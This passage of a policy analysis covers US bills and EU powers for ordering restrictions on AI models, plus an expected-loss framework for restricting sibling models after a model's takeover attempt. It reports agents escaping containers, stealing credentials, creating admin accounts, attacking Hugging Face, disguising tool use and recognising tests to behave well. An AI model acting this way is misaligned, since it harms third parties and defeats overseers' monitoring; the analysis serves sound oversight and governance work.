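Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the federal government order some of the steps. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. It would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency.

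Companies would first have to prepare. They would need the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill's main section also has "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title, echoing the toolbox that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. That framework would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, and would include these measures:

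- slowing the model down, or limiting its users or computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

However, the Secretary would only have to consider requiring this framework when writing the rules, and could then require just the basic switches. The last measure would help the Rowan company only if the earlier version predated the fault.

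The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or a shutdown mechanism.
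- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Rowan Research's behaviour over the weekend fits the last two triggers. The third has no minimum level of harm, so the OpenAI model that disguised a credential to get past a scanner might also qualify if it did so outside a test. This broad trigger leaves much to the Secretary's judgement, and the bill does not set a standard of proof. But the Secretary must consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

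A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. In Rowan Research's case, the duty to preserve weights would keep its checkpoints available to investigators. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, and a company that defied it could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

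### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can use it when a model's development, deployment or internal use poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make or release certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

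The government could therefore act before any harm occurred, which the Kill Switch Act allows only after one of its other kinds of incident. But the Secretary would have to connect the model to a very large potential harm. If the takeover attempt at Rowan Research failed quietly, the company could argue that an incident of that size was unlikely.

An order could restrict all or part of what the company does with a model. It could apply to particular users, uses or channels of access, or make use conditional on certain safeguards. This is flexible enough to cover every step that a single company can take:

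| Step | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting autonomy and tools | Possible, though missing from the basic list of switches | Yes, by requiring safeguards |
| Pausing agents only | Yes, as a "use pattern" | Yes, by restricting uses |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Yes, by cutting off the others | Yes, by restricting categories of people |
| Halting training | Not listed, though the list isn't exhaustive | Yes, since orders can suspend development |
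| Industry-wide pause | No, except by a separate order for each company | No, except by a separate order for each company |

The FRONTIER Act would also make its orders harder to keep in place than to issue:

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time. The order expires after 45 days at most.
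2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the outcome within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order requires a full written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding from the facts at that time.
4. The order has to state from the start what would end it. The company can apply at any time to have it lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

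According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. Under the bill, however, the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" and can choose the hearing officer. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a company might spend six weeks under restrictions before it reached a judge. The judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

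The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This would give the government evidence beyond the company's own account, though the company would still choose the auditor.

### Where the bills stand, and the powers Europe has

Neither bill is law. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed in September for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

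By late November Lieu's Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Trahan had published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but no new text had followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July version would have barred new state rules on auditing and incident reporting, but the outline would let states keep laws stricter than the federal ones. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends, when unpassed bills lapse and would have to be reintroduced. In January he becomes one of the leaders of a Democratic House.

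In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole EU market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

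These powers are poorly suited to an emergency. The Commission acts through evaluations and requests, and may hold a formal dialogue with the provider before requesting anything. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't cover Rowan Research while the company kept that model in-house.

Deadlines for reporting incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days. The EU's voluntary AI code asks companies to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, according to Zhang and colleagues. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days after the company becomes aware of an incident, which is a long time if a copy of the model is running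 outside the company's control on rented servers.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules that lead to specific measures. Only OpenAI's rule and the EU's powers are in use.

| Rule | Trigger | Standard of proof | Measures | Who orders them | Appeal | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | A severe alert from monitoring | Pause unless staff can show the alert is false | Pausing or ending the activity | Staff on call | Inside the company | When the company approves a restart |
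| Gruetzemacher's classes, adversarial | A system working against human control | Very high for the most drastic class | From isolating a system to shutting down power | More senior officials at each class | None described | When somebody verifies that the threat is gone |
| Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | None stated | From suspending an account to shutdown | Secretary of Homeland Security | To the Secretary, then an appeals court | None |
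| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination | Any restriction on development, deployment or internal use | Secretary of Commerce | Hearing before the Secretary | 45 days at most |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | The same | Full written finding | The same | Secretary of Commerce | Federal courts in Washington | 90 days, renewable |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties or systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" for measures to reduce a risk | Reducing the risk, restriction, withdrawal, recall | European Commission | EU courts | None set |

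The rule with the lowest standard of proof also authorizes the least damaging orders, which is sensible. But the Kill Switch Act allows a complete shutdown of a system on a broad trigger, with no stated standard of proof and no expiry date. The FRONTIER Act allows equally severe measures but requires the government to keep producing evidence for them.

If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that received a Homeland Security order could argue that the order was really about such a risk and therefore unenforceable. Both departments would then be in court while the model's status was in doubt.

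### Which of the Rowan models an order would reach

The law matters most for Rowan Research's sibling models, because the company will have switched off Rowan Research itself before any official responds. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under the FRONTIER Act applies to any model made by modifying the weights of a model it names, including by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It also applies to models developed after the order that learn in substantial part from the named model's outputs.

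Those two rules follow the family tree downwards only. The outcome therefore depends on which model the Secretary names:

| Model | If the order names Research | If the order names Base |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan Base | Not covered | Covered |
| Rowan Chat | Not covered | Covered, as a modified version of Base |
| Rowan Code | Not covered | Covered, as a modified version of Base |
| Rowan Mini | Not covered | Not covered, because it learned from Chat's answers before the order |
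| Rowan Research | Covered | Covered, as a modified version of Base |
| Rowan 2, the planned successor | Covered, if enough of its training text comes from Research | Doubtful, because it learns from a model that the order covers but does not name |

An order naming Research would stop the company from using Research's outputs to train its successor, but it would not affect Rowan Code, the sibling that customers run on their own machines. To cover Code, the Secretary would have to name Code or Base and find that the named model itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk. In the first days, the only evidence for that finding might be that Code and Research have the same parent.

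The Kill Switch Act has no rule for models derived from other models. It defines a "covered technology" as an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, but doesn't specify whether that means one model or a whole family. The Secretary could order a company to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". On a broad reading, that could be any of the company's large models, including Code. Mini might not be covered because it was cheap to train.

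The same ambiguity affects whether the company is covered. A company must sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model is a separate technology, Research fails both tests because it has no customers. A model released this year would fail the revenue test because it earned nothing last year, so Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would have been outside the law in the months after their release. The bill would therefore only work if the whole family counts as one technology. The Secretary could settle this through the annual updates the bill provides for both definitions.

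The European Commission has already chosen a broad reading. Its July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Under this reading, Base, Chat, Code and Research would be a single model, though Mini, which has its own weights, might not be included. The rule is simple to apply and hard to evade, but it would be unfair to Rowan Chat if the fault came from the reinforcement learning that Research received later.

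### Whether the July break-in would have counted

Broadband Breakfast describes the attack on Hugging Face as the breach behind the Kill Switch Act, but points out that the bill may not cover it. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time.

OpenAI's lawyers would therefore have a good argument that the exclusion applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. On that view, the test ended when the agents reached the internet. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court would have to decide whether a test continues after the agents have escaped.

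Even if the government won that argument, it would still have trouble showing that the bill covers the models involved. The research model behind most of the attack had never been on sale, and Sol had been on sale for two days when the break-in began. The poor fit may be due to timing, since the draft text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role.

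The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would test less if the law treated every bad result as an emergency. A narrower exclusion would serve that purpose equally well. It could cover anything that stays inside the test environment and stop applying when the model reaches a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and its emergency power has no exception for testing, so the research model would have been within its scope. The Secretary would have had difficulty showing a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, because the actual damage to Hugging Face was limited. Several hundred cooperating agents with access to a major software platform might have been enough for a provisional order. But OpenAI began containing its agents on the day it linked them to the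 attack, so the sibling problem would have remained, in this case what to do about Sol.

### The case for graduated powers, and the objections

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, bases his case for graduated powers on the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government wanted to deal with a specific danger and had to use export controls, a "blunt trade instrument". It had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected users worldwide. He argues that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and compares the proposed power with the recalls that regulators already order for contaminated food and defective cars.

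He is right that officials improvised in June, and a company is more likely to follow an order when it knows in advance what the order can require. But the June order was a partial measure that became a total suspension because Anthropic could not apply it selectively. A law with more intermediate steps would have the same result unless companies could carry out the partial orders. The Kill Switch Act would help with accounts and patterns of use but would not have solved the problem of nationality.

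Lieu's description is also more reassuring than the bill. He writes that the response is "graduated by design", with restriction first and shutdown as a last resort, but the bill lets the Secretary go straight to a shutdown if that is proportionate. He describes the power as applying to a model that poses a catastrophic risk, whereas the bill requires an incident to have occurred already.

Lieu cites polling in which 86% of voters support requiring a kill switch. Those voters were endorsing the existence of the switch, and who may use it is a harder question. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), the conservative commentator Jeff Charles warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the Secretary would have to consult other agencies and report to Congress. But a determination with no stated standard of proof and no end date leaves plenty of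 room for bad faith, especially against a company already in a dispute with the government. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and expiry dates are a good answer to this objection, and the Kill Switch Act could easily copy them.

Graduated powers may also make officials readier to intervene. A Secretary who would hesitate to shut down a product used by millions might restrict it for a month on thin evidence because a restriction sounds mild. If officials did this often, companies would learn to keep ambiguous incidents to themselves, which would undermine reporting duties that depend on companies noticing such incidents and disclosing them.

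The opposite worry is that officials would be too slow. The government would learn about most incidents from the company and then have to consult, write and serve an order, which would probably take longer than the agents needed in July. For at least the first day, the developer would in practice make the decision, whatever the law says. A government power would be most useful in the following weeks, when the company's staff are tired, its customers are angry and its managers are looking for reasons to restart.

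This suggests dividing the work into stages and shifting the burden of proof over time. On the first day, a company could apply OpenAI's rule to any step it can easily reverse, so Rowan Code would lose its permissions unless somebody could show that it was unaffected. Within a week or two, people outside the company would need to confirm that the attempt was real and examine the sibling models. After that, anyone who wanted to keep a restriction would have to justify it again every few months, as the FRONTIER Act requires. The company would have a strong reason to cooperate with the investigation, because clearing Rowan Code would be the quickest way to get it back on sale.

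## Choosing a step when the evidence is uncertain

In the first week, the Rowan company has to choose a step without knowing whether Rowan Code shares the fault that Rowan Research showed. Decision theorists usually compare the expected loss of each option, which is the sum of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The calculation takes four numbers, most of them guesses, so it is more useful for finding out which guess affects the choice than for settling it.

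### The expected-loss rule

The four numbers are:

- *p*, the chance that the sibling models share the dangerous disposition. Staff estimate it from the family tree and training records, and the calculation starts from whatever figure they reach.
- *H*, the harm to expect if the siblings do share it and the company changes nothing.
- *c*, the cost of a step, including harm to customers who lose service.
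- *r*, the step's residual risk, which is the share of *H* that remains after the company takes it. Business as usual has an *r* of 1. A step that removes nine-tenths of the danger has an *r* of 0.1.

If *c* and *H* are in the same units, the expected loss from a step is

c + p × r × H

and the company should take the step with the smallest total. To compare a milder step (c₁, r₁) with a stricter one (c₂, r₂), write down the condition for the stricter one to have the lower loss:

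c₂ + p × r₂ × H < c₁ + p × r₁ × H

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives

p > (c₂ − c₁) / ((r₁ − r₂) × H)

The stricter step is justified when the probability of the fault is higher than the extra loss the step would cause, divided by the extra harm it would prevent if the fault were there. This threshold can be far below one half, so the company can have good reason to restrict a sibling model that is probably harmless.

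### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Let *H* be 1,000 units. If a unit is $100 million, that is $100 billion of harm.

| Step | Cost (c) | Residual risk (r) | Better than the row above when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0 | 1 | – |
| Tighter permissions | 1 | 0.4 | 0.17% |
| Pausing agents | 5 | 0.15 | 1.6% |
| Pausing agents and vetting users | 12 | 0.08 | 10% |
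| Full withdrawal | 30 | 0.02 | 30% |

For example, pausing agents costs 4 units more than tightening permissions and cuts the residual risk by 0.25, so the threshold is 4 / (0.25 × 1,000), or 1.6%. Withdrawal leaves some risk because it doesn't reach copies outside the company. Halting training and an industry-wide pause are left out because they reduce the danger from future models, which needs its own *H*.

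The next table gives the expected loss for five values of *p*, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| Step | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | **1** | 10 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| Tighter permissions | 1.4 | **5** | 21 | 81 | 201 |
| Pausing agents | 5.2 | 6.5 | **12.5** | 35 | 80 |
| Pausing agents and vetting users | 12.1 | 12.8 | 16 | **28** | 52 |
| Full withdrawal | 30 | 30.2 | 31 | 34 | **40** |

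Staff don't need a precise *p*. At 10%, pausing agents and adding vetting both have an expected loss of 20, so someone who can't decide between 8% and 12% loses little by picking either. The loss is much larger when the step is far too mild. At 20%, business as usual has about seven times the expected loss of the best step.

The choice of step depends on costs as much as on probabilities. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers arrange fallbacks for customers in advance, partly to make restrictions easier to decide on. In this example, fallbacks that cut the cost of an agent pause from 5 to 3 would halve the threshold for pausing to 0.8%.

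Some steps may not belong in the sequence. Suppose vetting lowers the residual risk only from 0.15 to 0.14. Vetting would then be worth its extra 7 units only if *p* were above 70%, but withdrawal is already better than pausing agents once *p* passes about 19% (25 / (0.13 × 1,000)). The company should therefore skip vetting and go straight from pausing agents to withdrawal. The 0.14 figure is probably more realistic if the danger is a misaligned model rather than misuse.

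### Updating on a test

Suppose the company starts with *p* at 5% and has paused its agents. Staff now run Rowan Code through the scenario in which Research misbehaved. The test catches 80% of bad siblings and wrongly flags 10% of good ones.

Among 1,000 siblings in Code's position, 50 would be bad, and the test would catch 40 of them. It would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 good ones. So 135 siblings would fail, of which 40, or about 30%, would be bad. Of the 865 that pass, 10, or about 1.2%, would be bad.

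Either result would change what the company does. A failure raises *p* almost exactly to the point where withdrawal and vetting have the same expected loss. A pass lowers it below 1.6%, so Code can work as an agent again under tighter permissions. Averaged over both results, the expected loss falls from 12.5 to 9.7, so the test is worth up to 2.8 units, more than half the loss from the agent pause.

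Now suppose that a bad sibling often recognises the test and behaves well, which cuts the catch rate to 30%. Then 35 of the 50 bad siblings pass, along with 855 good ones. A clean result now leaves *p* at 3.9%, so the agents stay paused, and the test is worth only about 0.3 units. Staff can bring agents back on a clean result only if the test catches at least 72% of bad siblings.

The best evidence on whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour is recent and mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one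 task and are described in the post as very tentative. Even so, a fall in the catch rate as large as Fable 5.2's fall in cheating would ruin the Rowan test.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite problem at OpenAI, where all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose greatly improved its results when the description was correct and greatly worsened them when it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line peralice added revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

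If good models often misbehave in tests because they misunderstand what the tests are for, false alarms become a problem. Suppose the Rowan test still catches 80% of bad siblings but wrongly flags 40% of good ones. A failure then raises *p* to 9.5%, and a pass lowers it to 1.7%. The company would keep agents paused either way, so the test wouldn't help it decide.

Running the same test twice adds less than it appears to. Two independent passes on the original test would take *p* from 5% to about 0.3%, but a model that recognised the test the first time will probably recognise it again. Staff do better with a different kind of evidence. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model:

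- training did not reward it for subverting its developers;
- strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke it suggest no tendency to do so;
- it never tried during internal deployment;
- staff would notice reasoning aimed at subversion.

Only the second depends on the model's behaviour under test. The others rest on training records, usage logs and how well staff can read the model's reasoning. But a capable model can make the logs misleading too. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack disguised some of their tool use, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

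### OpenAI's choices in July 2026

OpenAI has published enough dates for us to apply the rule to its decisions, using only what its staff knew at each point. The dates come from the company's own account, because METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. The attack was not a takeover attempt, so *H* should be much smaller. Suppose a break-in at another company does 10 units of harm, a hundredth of the figure above, and stopping one test for a few days does 0.1. If stopping removes nearly all the danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds about 1%.

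#### 27 June and 7 July

On 27 June the on-call staff let the test continue, but stopping it was the better choice even without hindsight. The test asked agents to hack, so the network scan that set off the alert may have looked routine. If only one such alert in a hundred led to anything serious, stopping and continuing were about equally good choices. But staff already knew that the agents were misusing the software store, so one in a hundred seems too low an estimate.

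The decision to resume tests on 7 July, two days after staff found an administrator-level break-in, is harder to defend. The main evidence that resuming was safe was that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store had failed. Suppose the responders had put the chance of another escape at 20%, and the chance that three attempts would expose a remaining hole at 30%. After all three failed, the chance of another escape would still have been 15%. If they had started from 5%, it would have been 3.6%. If another week's delay meant losing 0.2 units, waiting was better whenever the chance of another escape was above 2%, as it was in both cases.

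The responders' *p* was also lower than the company's combined knowledge supported, because the leaders in charge had not heard what colleagues knew about the message board. OpenAI has since said that, "with the benefit of hindsight", early signals should have led to a quicker response. Before the July restart, one team could have given the other the missing information in a phone call.

#### 17 to 25 July

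On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced an intrusion by unidentified AI agents, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents, but it had just made repairs after a breakout by agents with the skills for such an intrusion. Searching its own records for traffic to Hugging Face would have taken perhaps a few hours. A check that quick is worth making even if the company's agents are very unlikely to be responsible. OpenAI's agents had stopped attacking Hugging Face by then, but they were still active inside OpenAI's network.

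The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. At 15:59 they broke out of their container onto the machine running it, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August, they would have had to pause by about 13:00 if the alert had counted as severe. Stopping tests does so little harm that staff should have stopped them first and investigated afterwards.

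OpenAI did better once it had made the connection. For the research model itself, *p* was close to 1 and *c* was small, so locking it away was plainly correct. The same reasoning applied to models derived from it, but OpenAI did not stop work on those until 25 July. The five-day delay was probably due to the need to find every job, since no such model was worth keeping in use. OpenAI was also justified in pausing research models that could run code. Two models had taken part in the attack, and a third had used the leftover keys on 19 July, so other models were likely to behave similarly. OpenAI has not said how much that pause cost. Experts told Fortune that computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

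#### GPT-5.6 Sol

By 21 July OpenAI knew that Sol had joined in the attack, so *p* was high for Sol too. The choice of step therefore depended almost entirely on *r*, the share of the danger that remained with customers' safeguards switched on, which OpenAI had not yet measured.

Withdrawing a widely used product on 21 July would have been very expensive, and keeping it on sale was defensible. But a less disruptive step, such as tightening permissions, needs much less evidence to justify it, and OpenAI could have required automated review for customers' agents while it measured how well the safeguards worked. None of the five actions it announced that day changed what customers' copies of Sol could do.

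### Weaknesses of the rule

#### The inputs are guesses

The example uses a residual risk *r* of 0.4 for tighter permissions. If the true figure were 0.2, the threshold for pausing agents would rise from 1.6% to 8%, and at a *p* of 5% the company should let agents keep working under the tighter permissions. No company has published a measurement of *r* after a takeover attempt, because there hasn't been a takeover attempt.

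A company can also work backwards to find how effective tighter permissions would have to be. With *p* at 5%, leaving agents running is the better choice only if tighter permissions remove at least 77% of the danger. Security staff can use evidence to debate whether they do. OpenAI, for example, checks its monitors against recorded incidents and simulated attacks (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). Such checks give a reasonable estimate of *r* for behaviour that staff have already seen, but the safeguards may be much weaker than *r* implies against a sibling that tries something new.

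#### A very large H swamps everything

A successful takeover might do far more than $100 billion of damage. If *H* is 1,000,000 units, every threshold in the example falls by a factor of 1,000, and full withdrawal beats the agent pause with vetting as soon as *p* exceeds 0.03%. Almost any suspicion about a sibling would then justify withdrawing the family. *Pascal's Mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes the general problem. In it, an unarmed mugger promises such a large reward that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it, even though the mugger is very unlikely to pay.

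One partial answer is to count the disasters that a strict step might cause. Withdrawing Rowan could send customers to a less careful company or leave defenders without tools. If it adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an equally large disaster elsewhere, then with *H* at 1,000,000 the withdrawal threshold is about 3.4% instead of 0.03%, and raising *H* further barely changes it. So a large *H* alone doesn't prove that the strictest step is best, but the decision now depends on the 0.2, which is another guess.

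#### Some harm cannot be undone

The formula measures a lost contract and a lost ability to intervene on the same scale. Losing the ability to intervene is worse than its value on that scale suggests, because it also removes every later chance to correct a mistake. In IST's *Q&A* (2026) on the five warning levels, Ritika Verma, who helped write the scale, says the line between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. A company can allow for this by raising *H*, but that leads back to the previous difficulty. The harm caused by a response can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies because a hospital lost its software.

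#### A scheming model can stay below the triggers

A scheming model pursues a hidden aim and takes care not to get caught. If it knows that the company brings agents back after a clean test, it will pass the test. Suppose that all 50 bad models among the 1,000 siblings pass, while the test still wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. Then 905 siblings pass, 50 of them bad, so a clean result slightly raises *p*, the probability that a sibling is bad, from 5% to 5.5%.

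The same problem affects the triggers. A model that could read the company's thresholds could keep its behavior just under them, and a company that saw no alarms would keep *p* low. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by Cotra, warns in its subtitle that this might be the last warning shot. That view is pessimistic, and the agents in July were hardly discreet. Even so, a company should keep some checks unannounced, and give more weight to how a sibling was trained than to how well it behaves. It should also prefer steps that don't depend on good detection. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still function when detection and verification work poorly, and cutting a network connection meets that standard much better than adding a monitor does.

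### Starting strict and relaxing later

The rule compares steps as if the company chose only once, but the company can choose again when it has the test results. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses a similar choice about developing wild land. If development is irreversible and better information is expected, waiting has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. For the Rowan company, the irreversible choice is to leave agents running while a sibling model might be using them.

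Suppose the costs in the example are spread evenly over ten weeks, but half the danger falls in the first week, before staff have searched for leftover accounts and cancelled old keys. A one-week agent pause then costs 0.4 units more than a week of tighter permissions, and it prevents a quarter of 500 units of harm if the fault is present. Its threshold is 0.4 / 125, or about 0.3%, instead of 1.6%. The threshold for a week's full withdrawal is 6% instead of 30%. So evidence that would not justify a strict step as a lasting policy can justify it for a week.

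Starting strict depends on stopping agents causing little immediate loss. If stopping them causes an immediate loss of 2 units, through half-finished jobs and departing customers, the threshold for the one-week pause rises to 1.9%, which is higher than the threshold for the lasting pause without that loss. A company that wants to start strict therefore needs to have practised stopping agents cleanly. It also needs the danger to come early, because a week's pause prevents very little if a sibling model is waiting for a better opportunity.

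OpenAI also started strict with the long-running model that disguised a credential. It says it made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. It has also described some bad actions that the safeguards missed and that it judged low in severity. In one, the model logged into other people's running machines, or tried to, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill if a timeout hadn't stopped it. The second looks more serious than OpenAI's rating, which matters because whoever relaxes a restriction also decides which failures count as minor.

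Strict-first plans usually go wrong when restrictions are relaxed. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment before anyone has removed the threat only recreates the conditions that made containment necessary, which fairly describes OpenAI's restart on 7 July. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* makes a related complaint about the long-running model. Iterating can work if it uncovers the underlying problem, but a company that keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". Requiring a written argument before each relaxation would help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar rule for training, under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model.

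There is a reasonable case for starting with a mild response. Most alarms will be false, and if a company shuts down its agents for each one, its staff will learn to stop raising them. A mild response also keeps customers' work going while staff find out what happened. Outside investigators face the same trade-off. METR says it was aware while drafting its report that a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting investigators in next time.

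A mild response may alert a hostile model in the same family. For the first week, the company should probably be quick to suspend whatever it can restore within hours, such as agents and network access, and slower to withdraw a service that people can't replace. Staff should know beforehand that if they raise a false alarm, the company will lose a week of agent use but they won't be penalized.

### Precaution and legal proportionality

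Some people would reject the calculation because nobody has a sound basis for *p*. The strongest form of the precautionary principle would have the company guard against the worst outcome without waiting for probabilities. One version of this, which decision theorists call maximin, is to compare the worst cases of all the options and choose the least bad. In the example the worst cases are 1,000 for business as usual, 401 for tighter permissions, 155 for pausing agents, 92 for adding vetting and 50 for withdrawal. Maximin therefore leads to withdrawal even if the chance of a shared fault is one in a million.

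*A Core Precautionary Principle* (Gardiner, 2006) limits maximin to cases that meet conditions adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. The threats must also be realistic. Rowan Research meets these conditions well because hardly anyone would miss it. Rowan Chat does not, because many people would lose something important if it were withdrawn. Precaution is therefore a good guide for internal models but not for products in general use. OpenAI's decisions to lock away its research model and keep selling Sol fit this distinction, though OpenAI did not give it as its reason.

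*Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) raises a more basic objection. Regulation carries risks of its own, so a principle that forbids risky actions also forbids the precautions, and is no use as a guide. Withdrawing Rowan Code, for example, might leave a power company's engineers without the tool they use to find security flaws. The objection is weaker against a one-week agent pause, whose risks are modest and easier to foresee, than against an open-ended withdrawal.

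Courts in Europe and elsewhere face a similar problem when they decide whether a government may interfere with somebody's rights. Under the proportionality test, they ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. Vetting that cuts the residual risk from 0.15 to 0.14 would have difficulty passing the third part of the test, and the expected-loss rule also rejects it. Alexy, in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (2002 in English), adds that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain its factual basis has to be. The thresholds in the example follow the same pattern, rising from 0.17% to 30%.

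The two approaches treat the distribution of losses differently. Expected loss adds everyone's losses together, so a small total can hide a ruinous burden on a few people. Suppose that 4 of the 5 units of loss from an agent pause fall on thirty hospitals that rely on Rowan Code to schedule operations. The total is still 5, so the company would still pause agents at any *p* above 1.6%. A court reviewing a government order would also consider the hospitals' position, and would probably ask whether they could keep the service with a person approving each change. The company should ask the same question, although proportionality binds governments and mostly not private firms. If exempting the hospitals on those terms avoids 3 units of loss and raises the residual risk from 0.15 to 0.17, the exemption is worth making at any *p* below 15%.
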